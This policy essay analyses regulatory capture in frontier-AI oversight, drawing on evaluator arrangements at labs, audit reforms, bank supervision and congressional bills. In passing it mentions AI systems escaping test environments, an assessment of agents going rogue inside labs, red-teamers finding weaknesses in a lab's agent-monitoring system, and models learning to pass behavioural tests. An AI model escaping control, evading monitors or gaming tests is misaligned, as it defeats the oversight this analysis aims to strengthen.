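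Mistaken models explain some of this, but Duflo and colleagues mention two studies that suggest the conflict of interest also played a part. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one rating agency, one that dealt with customers and one that only monitored existing ratings. The monitoring team was more accurate, and the gap between the teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that charges borrowers with one that charges investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged borrowers had more business at stake.

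Congress came close to adopting something like the Gujarat system. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new security of the riskiest kind. The final law instead told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never put it into practice. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the commission had recommended forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress declined. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

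Growth may also make the problem worse. In Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's (2012) model of the credit rating market, agencies inflate ratings more in booms, because more investors take ratings on trust. An agency then gains more by pleasing borrowers and risks less by being wrong. An AI boom could have the same effect on paid evaluators, because many customers would want a certificate and few would ask what it was based on. But AI failures may come to light during the boom, as the escapes from test environments did in the summer of 2026, whereas most bad mortgages looked fine until house prices fell.

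### How evaluators work with the labs in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has published more than most evaluators about its terms with the labs. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs. Its money comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* mention about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. METR does use significant free access to the companies' models.

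A lab therefore can't punish METR by withholding a fee, as a plant in Gujarat could with its auditor, but it can withhold the access METR needs for its most important work.

Evaluators' access has improved a lot. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a six-member METR team access similar to an employee's, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be expert and independent, which includes owning no shares in the company. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm that has a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to large businesses. Accenture is too big to depend on that partnership, but a public regulator might have preferred an evaluator without one. Anthropic and other companies have also pledged, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to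 work with independent auditors or evaluators, but in all these arrangements the lab decides which evaluators get access.

METR's most ambitious assessment so far ran at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at around twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

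METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore can't check the assessment for themselves. METR was free to state its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made cuts, and describe in general terms what was missing. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding research back.

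Anthropic's explanation was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, and a good reason for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. But a lab that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same explanation, and only the evaluator could tell the two cases apart.

A company's formal rights over an evaluation are a poor guide to how much it cuts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but it removed nothing and asked only for small changes. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis under the October arrangement, although EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)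 reports that it can still require redactions. The difference probably lies in what the evaluators saw. Jurkovic and colleagues had read only the company's internal risk report, which contained fewer trade secrets than eleven weeks of data and interviews. Evaluators with deeper access have better evidence for their conclusions, but the public sees a smaller share of it.

### Whether access makes evaluators timid

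METR has publicly criticised Anthropic several times. METR (2026) found in May that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise it. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR would be unlikely to write this if it only wanted to keep its access to Anthropic.

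The record is less reassuring about what evaluators get to examine. Midway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was nothing to redact. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR worried that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access, and that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR had that person's work reviewed by a colleague without the conflict. METR deserves credit for these disclosures, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have kept quiet.

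Other labs have also let in outside evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents used inside the companies could go rogue. In October, METR described how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found new weaknesses. All of this was voluntary, and the labs with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer, so these arrangements provide little evidence of how a reluctant company would behave.

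METR's donors might also be biased, since people who fund research on catastrophic AI risks tend to believe those risks are real and may prefer alarming results. METR's finding that the risk from the July models was low is evidence against a strong bias of this kind. Still, changing who funds an evaluator doesn't make it neutral, and it would help if evaluators with different backers examined the same lab.

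### Who would choose under the main proposals

According to *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to independent audits. Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives with the Republican Jay Obernolte. A House draft from June 2026 also provided for audits. But Gujarat had required audits for more than a decade before the experiment, and they were nearly useless. Requiring audits helps only if the law also addresses who picks the auditor and what the auditor can see.

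Trahan's revisions of November 2026 address both by having the government assign evaluators and guarantee their access. This comes closest to the Gujarat reform. With guaranteed access, a lab couldn't stop an evaluation halfway through, and an evaluator could write a harsh report without worrying about losing access to the next model.

Other proposals let AI companies choose their evaluators. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must buy services from one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways to meet the target, and lose their licences if they miss it. A California bill from 2025, SB 813, would have used licensed private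 bodies in a similar way and given some legal protection to developers they certified.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | What access depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the reform | Plant | Plant | Law |
| Gujarat experiment | Random draw | Common pool | Law |
| Credit ratings | Borrower | Borrower | Borrower's consent |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic's consent |
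| Regulatory markets | Lab, from a licensed list | Lab | Terms of the licence |

Regulatory markets would bring in expertise that governments struggle to hire. They also recreate the incentive behind Gujarat's false reports, because a lab will prefer the licensed regulator that asks for least. Keeping regulators honest then depends on the threat of losing the licence. Suppose a private regulator makes a profit of $20 million a year and could gain a one-off $30 million by going easy on a new client. With a 10 percent interest rate, a licence that earns $20 million a year forever is worth $200 million, so cheating pays unless the chance of losing the licence is above 15 percent. If the market is growing and profits rise by 5 percent a year, the licence is worth $400 million and the threshold falls to 7.5 percent. Growth can therefore make private regulators more careful, which is the opposite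 of what the rating model predicts. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the government catches the cheats, and in a boom it might have too few staff to try.

The government could check a handful of private regulators more easily than the labs themselves. But it would have to know enough to tell when a regulator was too lenient, and using private regulators is attractive mainly because governments lack that knowledge.

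If the government assigns evaluators, a captured agency could choose lenient ones. A random draw from a list of qualified organisations would leave officials less room for favouritism, but the labs would then try to influence who got onto the list. The draw would also work differently than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, because very few organisations can evaluate a frontier lab and each needs weeks to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that regulators should assign auditors for several years at a time where getting to know a client is costly. A non-renewable term of two or three years with one lab might be a reasonable compromise.

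### What an AI auditor can check

The Gujarat reform needed a second team that could measure the same pollution with the same instruments. Few measurements of AI safety can be repeated that way. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his co-authors proposed that outside auditors with secure access to private information should verify labs' safety claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. The paper defines four levels of assurance, from a limited audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if a company tries to deceive the auditor. With these levels, a lab that has had only a limited audit could no longer let customers assume it had undergone the most thorough one.

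Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Companies don't make standard, precise safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers haven't settled on methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model that does well on a behavioural test may only have learned to pass it. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be open, so that researchers can argue about it and standards can develop.

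Nobody knows the right answer to "how dangerous is this model?", which is a strong objection to paying auditors for accuracy but a weaker one to having audits at all, because many other useful questions do have answers. An auditor can find out whether a lab ran the tests it promised, whether it reported every serious incident, how it divided its computing power, and whether its monitoring was switched on, and a second team could check each answer. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, made a similar point when she said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

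Governments can also measure evaluators' skill to some extent. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by David Rahman, in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A government could hide known flaws in a test model, or known gaps in a set of incident records, and pay evaluators a bonus based on how many they found. This would reward diligence, but an evaluator good at finding planted flaws might still miss new kinds.

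Redaction is simpler to remedy, because the law could require evaluators to give the regulator the full report and the public a shortened one. In an earlier review, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of Anthropic's report, so the labs already trust some outsiders with such material. A regulator with the full text could overrule unjustified cuts. The regulator would also need very good security, because rivals and foreign governments would want to read the full text.

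### Who pays for the public regulator

Evaluations are cheap compared with what the labs spend. METR's autumn assessment took about 27 person-weeks, or half a year of one person's work. Even at $1 million a year for a top expert, the staff would cost roughly $500,000. Public agencies are more expensive because they have to employ people permanently, enforce the rules and defend their decisions in court.

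Taxpayers fund most of the bodies that oversee frontier labs, and a legislature can easily leave those bodies' budgets unchanged while the industry grows. Suppose the labs spend $10 billion a year, 100 times the regulator's $100 million budget. If the labs' spending doubles every year and the regulator's budget stays the same, the labs will be spending 800 times as much as the regulator after three years.

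| Year | Labs' spending | Labs' spending per dollar of a fixed $100 million budget | Budget from a 1% levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $100 | $100 million |
| 1 | $20 billion | $200 | $200 million |
| 3 | $80 billion | $800 | $800 million |
| 5 | $320 billion | $3,200 | $3.2 billion |

If lab spending doubles every year and the regulator's budget stays fixed, the budget shrinks relative to that spending by a factor of 32 in five years. If lab spending grew by 10 percent a year instead, the factor would be only 1.6, and an ordinary budget increase could make up the difference. A levy of 1 percent of lab spending would keep the ratio constant however fast the labs grow, without a legislature having to vote for each increase. This matters because politicians have often let financial supervisors' budgets stagnate during booms, as Dagher found.

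New York has chosen to charge the industry. The RAISE Act created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which bills the banks and insurers it supervises for its running costs, and the law extends this practice to large AI developers. Because the office bills for its costs rather than taking a share of the labs' spending, its income won't grow with the labs unless the state decides it needs more staff. The EU charges the largest online platforms a fee for their oversight, capped at 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide net income. That formula would work badly for AI, because a lab that spends tens of billions of dollars and makes a loss would pay nothing.

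A levy on AI labs' spending gives the regulator a stake in the industry's size. If a new safety rule led the labs to cut their spending by $20 billion, an agency funded by a 1 percent levy would lose $200 million. Officials would know that strict rules could shrink their staff, even if they didn't consciously think about it. A government that depends on AI investment has a similar conflict of interest, and the levy would extend it to the one office whose main job is supposed to be safety.

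The small number of labs makes a regulator's dependence on their fees worse. Before the financial crisis, the US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it oversaw, and a Senate investigation found that one of them, Washington Mutual, paid 12 to 15 percent of the total. Examiners found hundreds of serious problems at the bank over five years, but the agency did little to make it fix them, and the bank collapsed in 2008. In frontier AI, a single lab could easily pay a third of the levy. If that lab moved or threatened to move its operations, the regulator would stand to lose a much larger share of its funding than the Office of Thrift Supervision did.

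Basing the levy on past spending would weaken both effects. If the labs' spending doubled every year, their average spending over the previous three years would be about 29 percent of current spending. Legislators would therefore need to set the levy at about 3.4 percent of that average to raise as much as a 1 percent levy on current spending. The ratio would still be steady. A rule that cut spending this year would not affect the agency's budget until next year, and a levy of 1 percent of the average would then fall by only a third as much in each year that the average included the cut.

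The delay would help most in a slump. If the labs' spending went from $10 billion to $20 billion, $40 billion and $80 billion and then fell back to $40 billion, a 1 percent levy on the average of the previous three years would raise $233 million in the peak year and $467 million in the year of the fall. The regulator's budget would double just as the labs were laying off people it wanted to hire. The labs would object to a bigger bill in a bad year, and a bankrupt lab couldn't pay it, so the regulator would also need to save part of its income in good years.

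## Whether several regulators, expiry dates and public advocates resist capture

A well-funded regulator with reliable evaluators can still come to favor the labs, and if it is the only regulator, nobody else can correct it. Governments can divide its job among several offices, let outsiders watch it, or make its rules expire. They have tried all three in other industries, with mixed results. Congress is now arguing about how many governments should regulate American AI companies.

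### Splitting what regulators know

The standard argument for dividing regulators comes from Laffont and Martimort's *Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior* (1994; journal version 1999). In models of this kind, a regulator learns something about a company that the government doesn't know. The regulator can report it or keep quiet in return for a share of what the company gains. To prevent such deals, the government has to make reporting worth at least as much to the regulator as silence.

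Suppose a lab's new model has failed a safety test, and the lab has covered up an accident. If neither comes out, the lab releases the model on time and gains $100 million. If either comes out, the release is late anyway, and hiding the other saves only $20 million. An official who knew about both could demand almost $100 million for silence, perhaps in the form of a future job. The government would need a reward or penalty of about that size to keep the official honest.

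Now suppose one office sees only the test results and another sees only the accident records. The lab may refuse an official who asks for more than $20 million, because the other office may already have reported the lab. If both officials avoid that risk by asking for only $20 million, the government can keep them honest for $40 million. The split would save nothing if each secret were worth $50 million whether or not the other came out. It may also fail if an official gambles by asking for, say, $80 million in the hope that the other office has kept quiet.

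In *Multiregulation and Development*, Laffont (2000) points out a bigger weakness: such arguments assume the regulators don't collude with each other. If they colluded perfectly, the government might as well have one regulator. Giving two regulators different information makes collusion harder, because neither knows what the other has to offer. Laffont also warns against having two regulators supervise each other, since they can easily agree to overlook each other's failings.

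Splitting regulators also makes it harder for them to coordinate. In the example, neither office could notice that the failed test and the accident had the same cause. Several offices also need more staff than one. Laffont thought that developing countries, which have few trained regulators, should start with centralised regulation and divide it later. People who can evaluate a frontier model are scarce even in rich countries, so a government with only 30 of them may do better with one office than with three offices of ten.

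### When two approvals are better than one

Governments could instead give two regulators the same job and require both to approve an AI model. Laffont discusses an economic model of this arrangement by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz. Suppose each regulator wrongly approves 20 percent of dangerous AI models, through error or industry influence, and wrongly rejects 10 percent of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models approved | Safe models rejected |
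|---|---|---|
| One regulator decides | 20% | 10% |
| Both must approve | 4% | 19% |
| Either can approve | 36% | 1% |

Let ν be the share of models that are safe, W the benefit of releasing a safe model and V the harm from releasing a dangerous one. If p₁ is the chance of approving a dangerous model and p₂ the chance of rejecting a safe one, requiring both approvals is better than relying on one regulator when

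(1 − ν)(1 − p₁)p₁V > ν(1 − p₂)p₂W

If 5 percent of models are dangerous, a dangerous release must do about 11 times as much harm as a safe release does good. A routine chatbot update probably wouldn't meet that condition, but a model that might help someone make a biological weapon could easily meet it.

These figures assume that the regulators make their mistakes independently. If both rely on the same test report from the lab, they will approve the same dangerous models, and the second approval will only add delay. Two regulators that hire all their experts from the same few labs may have a similar problem.

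### The lenient state examiners

American banks provide the best evidence on how different regulators treat the same company. State and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both rate a bank's capital, loans, management and other features from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared the ratings that the two kinds of examiner gave the same bank. Because the turns follow a set schedule, federal examiners don't simply get the banks in worse condition.

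Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly offset this by upgrading them more often. Banks also reported worse loans, lower profits and more capital under federal examiners. Where state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, more banks failed and banks repaid less of their government aid.

Agarwal and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. Differences in the agencies' resources explained some of the gap, as did the greater weight state examiners gave to the local economy. A state examiner who is lenient with a bank because the town needs its loans may be making a mistake, but the leniency meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture only if the bank worked to bring it about.

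The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS 2012), the state supervisors' professional association, objected to an early version of the study. It said that state and federal examiners share their findings and often work together, so a rating can't be credited to one side. This objection is weak, because cooperation should make the two sides' ratings more alike. Its better objection was that a harsher rating isn't always the correct one, since an examiner who knows local conditions may have good reasons for leniency. CSBS also noted that, at the type of bank that supplied 86 percent of the observations, the early version had found federal examiners more likely than state examiners to upgrade as well as downgrade. Federal examiners may therefore have been readier to change ratings in general.

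CSBS added that federal supervisors had been lenient with the largest banks. None of the banks that received the most taxpayer help in the financial crisis was ever officially a "problem" bank. In November 2008, Citigroup's liquidity still had a rating of 3, although the federal supervisor of Citigroup's national banks was close to having to shut them for lack of funds.

Examiners seem to restrain a bank better when they work nearby. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that after a US bank regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks at the same time and place. The two studies are compatible, because an examiner can work near a bank without answering to the state's politicians.

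The bank system doesn't test Laffont and Martimort's theory directly, because the two examiners take turns seeing much the same information. Its main advantage is that each examiner's ratings provide a check on the other's, which let Agarwal and colleagues detect the leniency.

### What the bank study means for state AI laws

The study makes state AI laws look less promising. Jung and Makowsky found that state workplace inspectors also responded more to local unemployment than federal ones did. A state that wants data centres has a similar reason to be lenient.

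But state AI laws differ from bank supervision because a state-chartered bank has one home state, whereas an AI developer has to follow the laws of every state where it offers its models. If 49 states are lenient and one large state requires a safety test, a lab that sells the same model everywhere will have to run the test. The bank study is therefore most relevant to California, where several leading labs are based, and less relevant to states that would lose little if a lab disliked their rules.

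Banks also already had a tougher federal examiner, but American AI developers face no comparable federal safety law, so overriding state laws without replacing them would leave the public with less protection. Even a federal agency with real powers can be more lenient than the states, as were the two banking agencies that Carpenter and Moss describe, which displaced state mortgage laws. How much a regulator depends on the industry probably matters more than whether it is state or federal.

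### Congress and the state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so lasting preemption would require action by Congress or the courts.

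Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped to defeat the moratorium, released her own draft in March 2026. It would override at least some state laws but keep some state powers to protect consumers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. On the same day, House Democrats introduced a bill to protect state laws.

The June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not state laws on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that federal standards would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though state attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards. The draft used the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's SB 53, which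 suggests that state laws can serve as trials for federal ones.

Industry, civil-society and labor groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and co-leader of Public First, complained that it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. The research group LawAI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress shouldn't pass it as written. LawAI wanted the draft to override fewer state laws and give the federal government stronger powers.

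The FRONTIER Act's sponsors spent seven weeks gathering comments and narrowed its preemption before introducing it in July, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the remaining preemption. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a different draft, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan 2026, from Reuters). It would override state AI laws, but also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models. The negotiators had not yet published a text.

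The argument for one national rule is partly about cost. If 25 states each had a law that cost $200,000 a year to follow, a developer would pay $5 million a year. That is 10 percent of revenue for a company with $50 million in annual revenue and almost nothing for Anthropic, so differing state laws can be a barrier to entry. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) gives the example of a California law on training data that covers developers of every size, including start-ups and open-source projects. Congressman Scott Peters argues for uniform standards in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's announcement of the FRONTIER Act. A national regulator also needs only one team of scarce experts, rather than one in each state, and can use classified information about weapons.

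The argument for separate state rules is that a single national rule gives the labs a single target. If they weakened it, no state could fill the gap. States can also act while Congress is deadlocked, as it has been on AI.

Congress could set a federal minimum and let states add to it. This would protect the public better if the federal regulator were captured, but it would keep some of the patchwork of state rules. Congress could instead have one set of rules with many enforcers, as in the June draft. A captured federal agency then couldn't stop a state attorney general from suing a lab, but it might write rules so weak that there was nothing to sue over. A federal minimum is therefore probably the better protection against capture, and Congress could reduce the cost by exempting small developers from the states' additions.

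### Giving the public a seat

Regulators and companies that deal with each other for years often learn to cooperate, which saves both sides time. In *Tripartism*, first published in 1991, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite pointed out that the same conditions encourage capture. The usual remedies for capture, such as rotating officials or limiting their discretion, also make cooperation harder. They proposed adding a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right as the regulator to sue the company.

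Suppose a lab can save $50 million by skipping a required test, and the agency has agreed to look away. If a public advocacy group with access to all the records has a 60 percent chance of noticing and winning a $100 million penalty, the expected penalty is $60 million, which is more than the lab would save. If the group sees only half of the records and its chance falls to 30 percent, the expected penalty is $30 million, and the lab gains by skipping the test. A group that takes part in regulation without full information may therefore achieve little.

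A separate advocate may also look harder for problems. Laffont describes an argument by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole that an official who gets credit for approving projects has no reason to look for evidence against them. The government should therefore assign that search to someone else, and a public-interest group could do it.

The group could itself be captured, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted several groups to compete for the seat. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that they still underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. American AI politics gives some reason for this worry. ARI would be an obvious candidate for the seat, but its president also co-leads Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund. This doesn't show that ARI favors Anthropic, but Anthropic's rivals would surely object.

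The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which encourages American banks to lend throughout the areas they serve, offers a partial test of public advocates. The Scholars Strategy Network calls it an example of "citizen audits", because community groups could help define good service and use public data to check whether banks provided it. Regulators also consider a bank's record when it wants to merge, so the groups' complaints could threaten a merger. But critics accused some groups of demanding money from banks in return for dropping their objections, and in 1999 Congress required both sides to disclose such agreements. The law shows that outsiders can gain influence over banks, but it is weaker evidence that they always use it for the public's benefit.

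Full access would be harder to arrange in AI. A group that saw test results on biological weapons would need secure offices and vetted staff, and few groups could afford them, so there would be less competition for the seat. Whistleblowers could supply some of the missing information, but ARI says that the FRONTIER Act gives them no way to report violations.

### Insulating the agency

Governments can also protect a regulator from politicians who want it to be lenient with an industry. Laffont gives the example of a government that knows it will be tempted to approve mergers, so it leaves the decision to an agency whose staff have reasons to defend competition. A government that depends on AI investment could likewise leave safety decisions to an agency whose staff have reasons to defend safety.

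The United States usually protects regulators with a law that lets the president dismiss an agency's leaders only for good cause. Rachel Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, argued that this isn't enough to prevent capture, and that designers should also consider how an agency is funded, where its officials can work after they leave and whether states can enforce the same law. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's leaders had this protection, but by 2007 the agency had fewer than half as many staff as in 1980. The protection itself can also fail. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the FTC, although the law allowed this only for cause.

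The federal AI bills would do little to protect regulators from capture. The June draft would have put oversight in CAISI, with $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The FRONTIER Act would give the job to a new under secretary of commerce. Both are part of the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business, so officials might have to choose between helping the labs grow and restraining them. The government once had a similar arrangement for offshore oil, where one agency leased the fields, collected the royalties and enforced the safety rules. It divided these jobs among separate agencies after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill.

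Insulating an agency from politicians has a serious drawback, because it also makes the agency hard for voters to correct. If the labs captured the agency through its dependence on their expertise, a new government would have trouble repairing it.

### Cooling-off periods and records of contacts

A cooling-off period bars officials from working for the companies they regulated for a set time after they leave. American law, for example, makes senior bank examiners wait a year before joining a bank they recently examined. If AI regulators behave like bank regulators, a broad ban on such moves would prevent few abuses and could deter good recruits.

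Growth makes such a ban more expensive for the people it covers. A researcher who could earn $1 million a year at a lab gives up $1.6 million by taking a government job that pays $200,000 a year for two years. If the ban then keeps the researcher in another $200,000 job for a third year, the total rises to $2.4 million. If labs paid $2 million a year, the third year alone would cost $1.8 million. The researcher's knowledge would also go out of date faster if AI were improving quickly. A ban that covered only senior decision-makers and paid them while they waited would do less damage, and it would still cover the people whose leniency is worth most to a company.

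Governments can also require officials to record their contacts with companies. The records should include what each company asked for, so that researchers can compare its requests with later drafts of a rule. For many pending rules, the Federal Communications Commission already requires people who lobby its staff to file a summary of what they argued. Such records make capture easier to detect but may not prevent it. Companies can also move sensitive conversations to places the disclosure requirement doesn't cover.

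### Rules that expire

A legislature can write a law so that it expires unless lawmakers renew it. The beneficiaries of an outdated law then have to win a new vote, whereas normally they only have to block its repeal. The US aviation board that had kept new airlines out closed at the end of 1984, on a schedule set by the deregulation law of 1978. An expiry date can therefore close an agency that protected an industry, but in this case Congress had already decided to deregulate.

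Expiry dates also let politicians sell the same favour repeatedly, as the legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argued about temporary tax breaks in 2006. Congress introduced a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and renewed it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Companies had to keep lobbying for the credit, but the expiry dates didn't end it.

Useful laws can also lapse for unrelated reasons. Roll Call reports that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay the long-term renewal of a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats.

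Unusually, the June draft's audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years, along with its limits on state laws. If Congress did nothing, the labs would escape the federal audits but face new state laws, so both they and their critics would have a reason to negotiate. If the audits alone expired, the labs would only need to block their renewal, which usually takes 41 of the 100 senators.

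Renewal favors whichever side's resources have grown fastest in the meantime. If the labs' revenue doubled every year, it would be eight times as large at the end of the three years, while a public-interest group's budget growing by 5 percent a year would be only 16 percent larger. If both grew at the same rate, the balance wouldn't change. A better rule for a fast-growing industry might let exemptions and limits on state laws expire but keep safety duties in force until Congress replaced them. Some of those duties would become outdated or turn into barriers to new companies, so an independent body would need to review them regularly.

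### How the designs compare

The table assumes that the labs grow slowly in a slow-growth AI economy and quickly in a fast-growth one. But in 2026 the labs are growing very fast in an ordinary economy, so the last column is often the better guide to present conditions. Everything in that column is inference, because nobody has tested these designs in a fast-growth AI economy. The evidence in the third column comes from other industries.

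| Design | With slow growth | Basis for the slow-growth entry | With fast growth (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks split between regulators | Each regulator is harder to buy, but coordination suffers | Inference from theory | Too few experts to staff several offices |
| State regulators alongside a federal one | States may be lenient to protect the local economy | Evidence from banks and workplace inspections | One strict state can act while Congress is deadlocked |
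| Assigned evaluators, paid from a common pool | Reports are more truthful | Evidence from Gujarat | Works if there are enough evaluators and they have access |
| Public-interest group with full access | Can expose a lenient regulator, but may seek favours | Partial evidence from bank lending | Struggles to match the labs' money and expertise |
| Insulated agency | Can resist calls to relax rules to save jobs | Inference | Needs a budget that grows with the industry |
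| Cooling-off periods | Few abuses to prevent, and recruitment may suffer | Evidence from bank regulators' careers | Drives away experts whose pay is rising fast |
| Records of contacts | Make capture easier to detect | Inference | Useful if officials can read a growing number of records |
| Expiry dates | Can remove stale protections, but favours may be renewed | Evidence from single cases | Reopen bargaining when the labs are much richer |
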